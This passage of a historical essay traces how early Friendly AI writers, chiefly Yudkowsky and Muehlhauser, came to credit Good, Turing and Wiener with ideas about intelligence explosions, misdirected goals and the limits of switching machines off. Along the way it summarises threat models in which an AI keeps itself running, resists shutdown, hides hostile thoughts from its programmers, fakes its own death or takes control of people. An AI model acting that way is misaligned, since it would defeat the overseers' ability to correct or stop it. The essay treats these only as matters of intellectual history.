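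Yudkowsky told designers to plan for superintelligence within weeks or hours of takeoff, although a cautious forecaster might expect the change to take months or years. He compared this to a toll bridge, where someone estimating revenue cautiously would assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. None of the three had made this argument about safety margins. Yudkowsky also thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, partly because transistors work much faster than neurons. Vinge had used speed in a similar way when he argued against confinement.

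### Goals that go wrong

The old and new texts match most closely in Wiener's bottle factory and Yudkowsky's Riemann hypothesis example. In both, a machine ruins someone by doing exactly what that person told it to do.

Wiener expected bad results whenever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose that one has not fully explained to the other.

Yudkowsky thought the disaster could happen in two ways. An AI with the right ultimate goal might try to solve the problem as a favour to somebody, without looking far enough ahead to notice that converting the solar system into computers would kill the person who had asked. He thought simple checks would help, such as having the AI estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect and think much harder about the consequences when the number was large. Alternatively, the programmers might make solving the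 problem the AI's only ultimate goal, leaving out everything that surrounded the goal in their own minds, such as the need for somebody to receive the proof.

This missing context is nearly Wiener's diagnosis, but the two men disagreed about how much it mattered. Wiener thought people should expect such failures in the real world as well as in fairy tales. Yudkowsky wrote that giving an AI a goal like that would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", and he thought that if an AI tended to overlook the consequences of its actions, smaller mistakes in the laboratory would give plenty of warning. Anyone who had taken Wiener's article to heart would have been more worried.

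Yudkowsky had more direct sources for the problem. He remembered hearing the Riemann example from Minsky, and he knew of a real program, EURISKO, that had cheated on its own measure of success. Muehlhauser traces the general idea to Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), published a year before *Cybernetics*. In it, machines directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm interfere with everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists. There is no sign that Yudkowsky had the story in mind, but it gave science fiction readers a way to meet the idea without reading Wiener's article in *Science*.

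### Switching the machine off

Turing supposed that people could keep a machine subservient by cutting its power. Wiener doubted that people would realize in time that they needed to cut it. In 1970, Good thought the machine might choose its own operators and discredit its opponents.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky listed the belief that "someone can always pull the plug" among the assumptions that designers should not rely on. He said they should instead assume that the AI could hide hostile thoughts from them and had advanced nanotechnology. Good's machine takes over through salaries, ridicule and prisons, so it needs people to carry out its plans, while Yudkowsky's could do without them. The idea of nanotechnology came from Drexler's work, and Vinge had already argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined.

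Yudkowsky explained why a machine would try to stay on, which Good had not done. Most goals are more likely to be achieved if something with the same goal continues to exist and work towards it, so a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. It need not value its own life, since another machine with the same goals would do just as well. Yudkowsky called such aims "convergent subgoals" and included self-enhancement and, for many goals, turning human bodies into computing material. He did not think they were "a killer problem", because a machine with the goal of being Friendly would recognise that some of them defeated that goal. Muehlhauser finds the same idea in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program learns to protect itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death.

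Yudkowsky's remedy fits Wiener's problem very well on one point. He wanted a young AI never to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers, which would give them the information that Wiener's operator lacks. However, his argument for this was based on probability. He reasoned that an immature AI that decides it ought to hide something is much more likely to have gone wrong than to be right, so it should not act on that decision.

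### Motives instead of restraints

Good came closest to the central idea of Friendly AI in a 1959 IBM report, where he wrote of giving machines "the aim of serving human beings". His 1970 remark about watching a machine's motivation, in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, is also close. Few people in Yudkowsky's circle are likely to have seen either text. In his famous 1965 paper, Good asked only that the machine be docile.

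Yudkowsky divided the task that Good had stated in one sentence into three parts. Programmers had to get an AI to make particular decisions correctly, to learn what Friendliness is, and to want to learn it. He thought other AI research would have to solve the first two anyway, but not the third. He was nearly certain that programmers would make mistakes, some of them about ethics itself, so he cared less about getting the initial rules right than about building an AI that would correct those mistakes. In 1982 Good had likewise suggested asking an ultraintelligent machine to solve the problems of ethics. Yudkowsky added the condition that the machine must already care about getting the answer right.

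Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that people could choose a machine's motives came from evolutionary psychology. He imagined four equally able people competing to lead a tribe. One admits that she wants the perks. Another wants to serve the tribe and says, accurately, that she would do about as well as anyone else. A third makes extravagant promises she knows are false, and the others may notice she is lying. The fourth makes the same promises but believes them, because he overrates himself. He will probably attract the most support, so evolution favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. Because an AI has no such history, Yudkowsky thought it was as likely to become biased in favour of some tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself.

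None of the three had argued this way. Good took it for granted that a machine might be selfish. Wiener thought that people wanted their machines, like slaves, to be both fully intelligent and fully obedient, and that this was impossible. Yudkowsky would have replied that subservience doesn't apply to a machine without a resentful will. Wiener's comparison would have been an excellent example to criticize in Yudkowsky's chapter against "controlling" AIs, but he criticized Asimov and Hollywood there instead.

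| Claim | Nearest earlier passage | Early Friendly AI version | Main difference | Nearer source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will improve machines | Good, 1959 and 1965 | A seed AI rewrites its own code | Good's 1965 machine already surpasses people; a seed AI need not | Vinge; EURISKO |
| The change may be fast | Good's "explosion" | Hours or weeks to superintelligence | Speed is also a safety margin for designers | Vinge; trends in computer speed |
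| A machine may carry out the wrong goal | Wiener's bottle factory | The Riemann hypothesis disaster | Wiener expected it; Yudkowsky blamed incompetence | Minsky; EURISKO |
| Switching it off may fail | Good, 1970; Wiener, 1960 | Designers cannot count on pulling the plug | Physical power instead of political influence | Vinge; Drexler |
| People must design its motives | Good, 1959 and 1970 | An AI that wants to be Friendly and to learn how | Rests on a theory of where human motives come from | Evolutionary psychology |

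### Why Yudkowsky first expected a moral superintelligence

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an autobiographical essay from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that in 1997 he had believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. When someone asked how he knew, he dismissed the question. He had used his intelligence to work out his own moral code, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that a much more intelligent being would be much more moral.

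He also had an argument he liked to call formal. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better or worse than any other, so nobody can object to building a superintelligence because things might turn out badly. He concluded that people should build one. By 2008 he thought he had wrongly assumed that whatever is right must also be an argument that would persuade any possible mind. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he described his larger error as taking "a mysterious view of morality".

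This early optimism makes it very unlikely that Wiener had persuaded Yudkowsky by 1997. Wiener's examples depend on a machine being highly effective and still having the wrong purpose. Yudkowsky could have read the article and decided that it applied only to stupid machines, because a clever one would see what its owner really wanted, but then he would have been rejecting Wiener's warning.

Yudkowsky's optimism is even stronger evidence about Good's influence, because he had probably read Good's paragraph in Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky enthusiastically accepted the intelligence explosion but took no notice of the next sentence, where Good adds the condition that the machine be docile.

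### What changed his mind

*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the essays, dates the change to roughly 2000 to 2003. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it began when Yudkowsky realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. On his theory, their preference would then count for nothing. But it gave them a reason to oppose his project, and he had thought that nobody could have a legitimate conflict of interest over the Singularity.

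He therefore started to consider how people might give an AI its goals, as a contingency plan. *Rationality Reading Group*, a discussion guide to the essays, explains that this plan gave him a line of retreat, so he could gradually reconsider his views on morality. The guide adds that he fully recognised his mistake when he began to think of an AI as an optimisation process. Such a process steers the world towards some outcome, and it can do so without a conscience.

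Yudkowsky became afraid only later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September 2008, he recalled that he had once accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity but had still thought the Singularity invulnerable. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car crashes but does not wear a seat belt.

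*Creating Friendly AI* reads like the work of someone at this stage. Yudkowsky warned that failure could do unlimited harm, but he doubted that making Friendliness survive faulty programming would be "that hard" once the AI could write the code itself. Goertzel, who knew him then, mostly online, remembers him as more excited than frightened. He had the impression that Yudkowsky hoped to solve the problem himself before anyone else could build an unfriendly machine. Goertzel says Yudkowsky was later increasingly impressed by how hard it was to define "friendly" and to make an AI keep its goals as it grew more intelligent.

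None of the turning points in Yudkowsky's account involves reading Turing, Wiener or Good. This is not conclusive, because he was writing five to eight years after the events and, in describing how he reasoned his way out of a mistake, may have forgotten what he was reading at the time. But the account is unflattering to him, and *The Singularitarian Principles* confirms that by 2000 he was already describing his faith in super-ethical machines as a former belief. His first motive also suggests that he was not borrowing from the three, because he wanted to remove a reason for people to quarrel over his project, which had not been Wiener's or Good's concern.

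### Could he have absorbed the ideas without remembering where?

A text can influence people who have forgotten it, as Mendel's paper may have influenced Correns. Yudkowsky had probably seen Good's paragraph, and he had heard at least one relevant example from Minsky, who might have learned to think that way from Wiener. Wiener's warning also circulated widely. His last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), won a National Book Award after his death. Brain Pickings, a literary website, quotes its passage about entrusting decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine", of which people must ask the right questions in advance. Thirty years later, someone could have picked up the idea from a teacher or a novelist who had read Wiener, and never learned its source. On this view, Yudkowsky left the three unnamed because their ideas had become common knowledge.

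This explanation is quite convincing for self-improvement, because Good's idea has a known route to Yudkowsky through Vinge. It is much less convincing for the problem of purposes, where the only identifiable intermediary is Minsky, and nobody has shown that he got the idea from Wiener. It also does not explain the order in which Yudkowsky reached his conclusions. If he absorbed his views from Good, he accepted Good's sentence about self-improvement by 1996 or soon after, but only began to worry about the next sentence, on keeping the machine under control, about four years later.

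The case that Friendly AI writers reached these ideas independently starts from how often other people have had them. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and a work by Cade, both listed in Muehlhauser's timeline, described rival powers building superhuman computers, one of which ends up ruling the world. Both appeared in 1966, so neither writer is likely to have copied the other. Yudkowsky also seems to have worked out Friendly AI for himself. He went by way of an argument about the meaning of life and a theory of tribal politics, and made mistakes that he later disowned. He would hardly have needed such an indirect route if he had found the conclusion in Good.

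These detours are good evidence that he largely worked out the problem of motives himself, with help from evolutionary psychology. But he got the idea of self-improvement from Vinge, who may have got it from Good.

### The five tests applied

Turing's 1951 prediction does badly on all five. Before 1996 Yudkowsky could have found the full script only in an archive or a little-read biography, and nothing suggests that he did. He named Turing for his work on computability, not for any warning. The idea that machines will take control is too common to identify a source, since Butler and dozens of novelists had used it. Without the two radio talks, *Creating Friendly AI* would almost certainly have been the same book. Turing may have influenced Good in conversation, but the evidence for that doesn't cover the intelligence explosion.

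Wiener passes the access test, since his article and books were widely available in libraries, but he fails the acknowledgement test. Yudkowsky took the golems behind his term "golemic", which he used for one kind of misunderstood wish, from Terry Pratchett and not from Wiener, whose last book had a golem in its title. His other examples in that chapter are a man turned into a baby, another turned into a tortoise, and a third who gains eternal life in hell. The only figure he shares with Wiener's article is the genie, which any writer might use. If Wiener had never written about purposes, Yudkowsky might not have had the Riemann example, but only if Minsky had based it on something he learned from Wiener.

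The case for Good's influence is the strongest of the three, but it rests mainly on evidence that Yudkowsky had access to his work. Yudkowsky had very probably read Good's famous paragraph by 1998, and he may have come across Good again by about 2003, when he was taking up Bayesian statistics, which was Good's field. But he did not acknowledge Good in the texts where he explained self-improvement, and he preferred the terms "recursive self-enhancement" and "hard takeoff" to Good's "explosion". Bostrom's sentence about the last invention is a much clearer example of specific borrowing from Good than anything in those texts. Yudkowsky could also have learned from Vinge almost everything he could have learned from Good.

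It is harder to say what would have happened without Good. Vinge might have explained the runaway less clearly in 1993, but he had reached the idea of the Singularity by writing fiction, and in 1932 Campbell had published a story about machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky would probably still have borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library and read page 47.

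## When did the Singularity Institute begin to cite Good and Turing?

In January 2006 Yudkowsky still thought there was hardly anything to cite. He was writing a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, for a book that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković were editing for Oxford University Press. In a draft dated 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) said he had not neglected the major works on the catastrophic risks of AI. As far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)".

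By then Wiener's article was more than 45 years old, and Good's 1970 article more than 35. If Yudkowsky had remembered Good's machine that chooses its own operators, a chapter on this subject was the obvious place to mention it, though he might have read both articles and thought them minor. He thanked thirteen people for their comments, including Bostrom, Hanson and Goertzel, but the sentence was still in the August draft, so apparently none of them had convinced him that he had missed anything. This is the best direct evidence that the early Friendly AI writers did not think of themselves as continuing an older literature.

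Yet Yudkowsky cites Good in the same chapter. He gives "Good 1965" as the reference for recursive self-improvement, and later mentions "what Good (1965) called an 'intelligence explosion'". The two statements are compatible if he saw Good as the source of a mechanism and not as someone who had written about the danger. The 1965 paper partly supports that reading, since Good gave the problem of control only half a sentence.

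Yudkowsky did not rely on Good to show that the explosion was plausible. For that he turned to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The behaviour of a reactor depends on a number, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to self-improvement. If each improvement leads to k others on average, one improvement produces a total of

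1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements when k is below 1. With k at 0.9994, the total is about 1,700 and the process dies out. With k at 1.0006, it has no limit. A tiny change in the design could therefore separate an AI that stalls from one that takes off. Good had written of an explosion and of a critical size, but he had not worked out anything like this. Yudkowsky took the history of the reactor from a book by Richard Rhodes.

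Later writers cite the chapter as Yudkowsky (2008) because the book came out that year, but the draft shows he was crediting Good by the summer of 2006. He may have done so earlier in something shorter. Good's name was also becoming easier to come across, because Ray Kurzweil had mentioned the intelligence explosion in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*.

### A school of his own

A year later Yudkowsky gave Good a much more prominent place. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay published on the blog of MIRI (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, he complained that people were using "Singularity" for three different ideas. Each idea had a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

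The Accelerating Change school holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil among its advocates. The Event Horizon school holds that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction, and in its strong form, that nobody can predict that future at all. He listed only Vinge as an advocate. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter. In its strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, as in his reactor example. He named Good and himself as advocates.

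Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims did not. Someone who extends today's trend in computer speeds to 2099, for instance, assumes that the period after superhuman AI is predictable and that such an AI will not speed up the trend. He disliked seeing the three mixed together into "Singularity paste".

In his 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky credited Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* with the insight that enhanced minds are better at enhancing minds. By 2007 he credited the same idea to Good and placed Vinge in a different school. The essay says plainly that Vinge coined the term "Singularity", and nothing in it suggests that Yudkowsky was trying to hide a debt to a novelist. He changed the credit because he wanted to discuss the mechanism separately from the limit on prediction, and Good had already named the mechanism.

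However, Good fits Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion school only loosely. Yudkowsky's main example is people with brain-computer interfaces who design better ones, whereas Good wrote about machines. LessWrong's wiki later repeated the scheme and listed only Good beside the intelligence explosion, so readers would have taken him for the sole founder of a position that Yudkowsky had defined.

### Good in the first sentence

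By 2010 the institute was using Good to introduce itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues opened the abstract of their short paper on long-term catastrophic risks by saying that Good had proposed in 1965 that machines "would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter". Good's paragraph is about machines that design other machines. In 1962 he had considered letting a machine improve itself, so the paraphrase isn't unfair, but it is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than to Good's 1965 paper.

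The abstract also treats "the Singularity" as another name for Good's intelligence explosion and cites Vinge for it, which mixes ideas that Yudkowsky had separated three years earlier. The paper was a seven-page introduction for newcomers and had little room for such distinctions.

The paper does not use Good's work after the abstract. The section on how suddenly an intelligence explosion might happen does not cite him, and he is not in the recommended reading, where four of the six works are by Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Turing and Wiener are not in the reference list. "Good 1965" serves here as what Henry Small called a concept symbol, a reference that stands for an idea. The paper describes the institute as interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and it dismisses robot rebellions as "the stuff of science fiction". Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, made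 a better opening for such a paper than one of Vernor Vinge's science fiction novels.

The philosopher David Chalmers made fuller use of Good in the same year. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) credited the basic argument to Good's 1965 article and split it into premises, so that a critic can say which one he rejects. The first premise is that there will be AI as intelligent as people. The second is that, if so, there will later be AI more intelligent than any person, which he called AI+. The third is that, if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Good's reasoning supports the third premise, because a machine that surpasses its makers should also be better at designing machines, and its successor should be better still.

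The institute already knew of Good, whom Yudkowsky had been citing for four years, but Chalmers made the citation respectable by using it in a peer-reviewed journal. Muehlhauser later wrote that AI risk had finally become a mainstream topic in analytic philosophy with this paper. A reader of his timeline was less impressed and compared the paper's importance to that of *The Terminator*, which had also brought old ideas to a wider public.

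### Muehlhauser's two histories

In March 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, posted a narrative history of AI risk on LessWrong, the blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. He soon followed it with *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his timeline of early ideas up to 1993. Research assistants did much of the work. The posts and their comments show, almost as it happened, how he and his assistants assembled a list of predecessors for Friendly AI.

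In 2012 Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, called its founding text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, both frustrating and brilliant, and complained that it cited almost none of the relevant work. He named over thirty texts that Yudkowsky could have used, including most of Good's writing on the subject (his papers of 1959, 1970 and 1982), and quoted the remark about "no existing major works to cite" as a sign that the habit had continued. His list omits Wiener and also Good's 1965 paper, perhaps because everyone at the institute knew that paper by then.

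In the narrative history, Muehlhauser wrote that nobody had founded the kind of association Good called for in 1970 until the Extropy Institute appeared in 1991 or the Singularity Institute in 2000. There is no sign that its founders knew of Good's proposal. According to a comment from the time, the first article to cite Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence was one that Muehlhauser was about to publish. Until then, people had mostly noticed the paper for what it revealed about Good's wartime work with Turing.

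Muehlhauser arranged the timeline by idea and labelled many of the old ideas with new terms. He listed the "fragility & complexity of human values" and "perverse instantiation" under 1947, and illustrated them with Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people too well. He listed the "treacherous turn" under 1977, beside a novel about a program that fakes its own death. "Perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn" both came from a book by Bostrom that had not yet been published. Merton had warned about starting with a finished idea and searching the past for earlier glimpses of it. This method is good at finding resemblances, but it can't show who read whom. Muehlhauser seldom tried to find out, although he concluded that the ideas had passed "from mind to mind".

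The two posts also differ on who first had the idea of self-improving machines. In the narrative, Muehlhauser credited "The Machine", a 1935 story by John W. Campbell, with what may be the earliest description. In the story, the inhabitants of a distant planet set a thinking machine to work on making a better one, and it advances faster and faster as it improves itself. In the timeline, he omitted the story and credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1959, with von Neumann coming close ten years earlier. He can hardly have omitted the story because it was fiction, since the timeline includes several novels and a play.

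### Nobody thought of Wiener

Wiener appears in neither post, although his bottle factory example would have fitted well under the timeline's entry for Williamson's robots. There, Muehlhauser referred readers to other works about machines that carry out a goal in the wrong way: a short story and two novels by Asimov, a 1974 article called "Can Robots Be Moral?", Minsky's 1984 afterword and two papers by Yudkowsky.

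Muehlhauser was looking for exactly this kind of text, had assistants to help him, and asked readers of the narrative to suggest anything he had missed. People who commented on the timeline proposed an earlier remark by Good and another lecture by von Neumann, but not Wiener's article, which had appeared in one of the world's best-known scientific journals. One compiler can overlook a famous paper, but it is much less likely that all his readers would have failed to mention it if their community had known it well. The omission is therefore good evidence that, even in 2012, these people had not learned of Wiener's warning from one another.

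The omission also left a critic out of the timeline. One reader complained that Muehlhauser had included only people who believed in the danger. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion before 1993, and the reader answered that people do not bother to attack an idea until it becomes popular. But Arthur Samuel had attacked a closely related idea in 1960, writing in *Science* that a machine is not a genie. Samuel was replying to Wiener, so anyone who had missed Wiener was likely to miss Samuel too.

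### From "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion"

Muehlhauser was also writing for academics that spring. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) appeared in a volume from the scientific publisher Springer. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments while the chapter was under peer review, and he posted a preprint on 31 March.

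On the first page, the two authors ask how likely an intelligence explosion is and what its consequences would be, and say that others have discussed these questions before. They cite Turing's work from 1950 and 1951, four papers by Good (1959, 1965, 1970 and 1982), von Neumann, Minsky, Solomonoff and Vinge, and then Yudkowsky. One of the institute's formal publications now included both Turing's prediction that machines would take control and Good's intelligence explosion, six years after Yudkowsky had found no major works to cite.

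Muehlhauser applied a looser standard in the chapter than in the timeline. He had excluded Turing's 1950 paper from the timeline's entries because it was only about whether machines could think, but in the chapter he cited it among the earlier discussions of an intelligence explosion. He dropped the timeline's novels and stories but kept Minsky's 1984 text. The citation "Minsky 1984" does not show that this text was an afterword to a science-fiction novella by Vinge.

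The table shows whom these authors credited with the idea of runaway self-improvement, and what they called it.

| Date | Text | Credit for the idea | Main term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky's letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* | Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Singularity |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky's draft chapter | Good | Recursive self-improvement |
| 2007 | *Three Major Singularity Schools* | Good and Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion, as one kind of Singularity |
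| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Good | Intelligence explosion, "later" called the Singularity |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Good | Singularity |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser's narrative history | Campbell, then Good | Intelligence explosion |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | A list that includes four papers by Good | Intelligence explosion |

The change of term from "the Singularity" to "intelligence explosion" favored citing Good over Vinge. Vinge is the novelist who made "the Singularity" popular, so a writer explaining that term naturally starts with him, but an explanation of "intelligence explosion" has to start with Good. Much of Good's growing prominence in these texts may therefore come from the choice of words.

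The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013, and that spring Yudkowsky published a report called "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". The name change looks like the last step in the same process, but it also had a commercial cause. Singularity University, a separate organisation Kurzweil had helped to found, had just taken over the institute's annual conference, and the institute had agreed to change its name so people would stop confusing the two.

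### Why did they want ancestors?

When Wei Dai questioned whether the timeline had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce hero worship and counteract people's tendency to revere whoever brings them good information. If someone learned about the intelligence explosion from Yudkowsky, he said, it might help to know that Good had written about it twenty years before Yudkowsky was born.

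The narrative history served this purpose awkwardly. Muehlhauser gave Yudkowsky the longest of its three biographical sections, beginning with his test scores as a child. One reader objected that it was too early to put him in "the pantheon of history", and that outsiders accused LessWrong of worshipping him because of such treatment. Another thought the post read like a school textbook. A third, joking about religious fanatics, reported that it had cut his hero worship by 20 to 40 per cent. These reactions make the stated motive more believable, because they show that reverence for Yudkowsky was already being discussed on the site and was a source of embarrassment.

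Academic respectability also mattered, as readers pointed out. One reader of the narrative asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people often dismissed AI risk as "straight out of science fiction". Vinge did teach computer science, but he is still "Novelist Vernor Vinge" in the surviving copy of the post. A reader of the timeline suggested that it could "signal to the casual reader" that publications on the subject went back many decades.

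The institute was also publishing more peer-reviewed work. Muehlhauser wrote in March 2012 that it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced from 2001 through 2011. Reviewers expect authors to discuss earlier scholarly work. This explains why the long list in the Springer chapter appeared when it did, and why the chapter left out the novels in the timeline. It doesn't explain the timeline itself, because a writer concerned only with respectability would not have filled it with robots and killer computers.

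Giving fair credit is a simpler motive, and there is good evidence for it. Muehlhauser publicly criticised a colleague for citing too little, which did not obviously help the institute's reputation. He also had a personal reason to put Good first, because Good's paragraph had converted him, as page 47 of Vinge's collection had converted Yudkowsky. Once Muehlhauser was running the institute, it was likely to give Good more prominence even if nobody was trying to impress academics.

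Muehlhauser said he also read the old texts in case they contained a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, but "This did not turn out to be the case". By 2012, then, the ideas were already in use, and he was finding out who else had had them. His remark is strong evidence that this list of ancestors was drawn up afterwards. It is weaker evidence of where the ideas first came from, because Muehlhauser had learned the subject partly from Good's famous paragraph and partly from people who had read Vinge. Some of the ideas he recognised in the old papers could therefore have come from those papers through other writers.

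### Good's change of mind

Neither of Muehlhauser's posts mentions the last known statement on the subject by Good, who died in 2009. The documentary film-maker James Barrat found it while researching *Our Final Invention* (2013), a popular book about the dangers of AI whose title echoes Good's "last invention". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, Barrat describes visiting Virginia Tech to meet Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and gave Barrat a copy of some biographical notes.

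Good had written the notes in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read them out at the ceremony, and Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew they existed. Good wrote about himself in the third person and recalled that his 1965 paper began with a sentence about the survival of man. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and that "we are lemmings".

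Barrat had always classed Good with optimists such as Kurzweil. After reading the notes, he concluded that he and Good both believed the intelligence explosion would end badly. Barrat's readers therefore met a Good who had changed his mind, which made him a more dramatic figure than his technical paper about nerve cells and meaning did. The change also made him less awkward to cite as someone who had warned of the danger, because the opening sentence of the 1965 paper argues for building the machine quickly.

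The notes are good evidence of what Good thought in 1998, but the turnabout was less complete than Barrat suggests. Good had already given the extermination of the human race as one of two possible results in 1959, and in 1970 he had described how a machine might imprison its opponents. Late in life he came to think a fatal outcome more likely. Barrat does not discuss either text in the extract. He writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion followed two years later, but Good had described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Barrat also suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy may have been on Good's mind as he developed the idea. Both happened years after the lecture, and Kennedy was still alive when Good finished his first draft of the 1965 paper.

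The founders of Friendly AI had no chance to read the notes, so the notes can't have influenced them. They came close to having that chance, because Good wrote the notes in the same year that he didn't answer Hanson's invitation to comment on Vinge's essay.

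## How did books and statements after 2014 settle on the same ancestors?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments about intelligent machines to a far larger public than the Singularity Institute had reached, and included a short history of them. In the first chapter, Bostrom suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. He introduced Good as the chief statistician of Turing's wartime codebreaking team and quoted his famous 1965 passage, including the condition that the machine be docile. He credited Vinge's essay with popularising the term "singularity", but avoided the word because he thought it had acquired utopian associations.

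Bostrom also complained that most pioneers of AI had given no thought to its dangers. He listed some exceptions in an endnote, starting with Wiener, and quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. The others were the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who had described his worries to a historian of AI in the 1970s; Good, for the association he proposed in 1970 and his 1982 paper; and Minsky, for his 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella.

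Muehlhauser had found the items by Good and Minsky two years earlier. Hardly anyone had noticed Good's proposed association before then, so Bostrom probably learned of it from Muehlhauser or from someone who had worked with him. Bostrom must have found Wiener elsewhere, because Wiener appears in neither of Muehlhauser's histories.

### Who added Wiener?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is the obvious candidate for popularizing Wiener as an ancestor, since he has quoted him more prominently than anyone else in the field. In November 2014, when Russell explained the danger of badly specified goals in an online discussion, he used the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, and did not mention in that passage that Wiener had told two of the three stories. By 2016 he was quoting Wiener's sentence in *Scientific American*, and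 he discussed Wiener's warning in the main text of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on controlling AI.

Russell did more than anyone else to make Wiener a standard reference, but Wiener was already in the literature on AI risk. Jonah Sinick had compared Wiener's article with *Creating Friendly AI* in 2013. *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, mentioned Wiener as an exception to a complaint, but only in an endnote, and few readers look those up. Sinick's post came out early enough to have reached Bostrom, but nothing else connects them. Markoff's newspaper story about Wiener's unpublished essay also appeared in 2013, and could have reminded several people of him at once.

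Philosophers of computer ethics, the study of the moral problems that computers raise, already saw Wiener as an ancestor in 2012, when Muehlhauser's readers failed to think of him. The philosopher Terrell Bynum regarded him as the field's founder, and *The history of digital ethics* cites 2008 work by Bynum for the point that Wiener warned of AI before anyone had coined the term. These philosophers valued Wiener mainly for his concern about people using machines to control other people, so they had no particular reason to mention him to anyone designing a self-improving AI.

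Both groups appear in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection for which the literary agent John Brockman asked 25 contributors to respond to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. By then, people on both sides of the argument were claiming Wiener as an ancestor. Russell took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's 1960 article. Another contributor, who thought fears of superintelligence misguided, admired Wiener for using his book to celebrate the discovery that physical systems can carry knowledge and pursue purposes.

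### Good and Turing in recent papers

Scholars now routinely cite Good as the first source for the intelligence explosion. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law obliges states to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, and they cite Good's 1965 paper in a footnote as an early treatment of the intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord credits Good with introducing the idea.

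The most prominent recent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They ask what will happen if AI systems take over the work of building their successors, and urge governments to prepare. They begin by stating that "computer scientists have long theorized" that AI systems would design ever-better successors and rapidly outperform people. They cite Good's paper, Turing's Manchester talk and an article published in *Science* in March 2026, though the last is rather recent to support a claim about what people have "long theorized". They cite Good again in their conclusion, where they write that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in human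 history.

Good is the right source for the idea of machines that design their successors. Turing said in his talk that machines would soon outstrip people, but he expected them to do it by learning and by talking to one another. His talk therefore supports only the second half of the sentence.

None of the paper's 92 references is to Wiener, Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Vinge would have suited the sentence well, since he taught computer science, while Good was a statistician.

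Shorter accounts of the paper don't mention Good either. The summary on GovAI's web page *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026) is addressed to policymakers and contains no history. According to 董's Chinese news story *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton posted on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

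### The lists side by side

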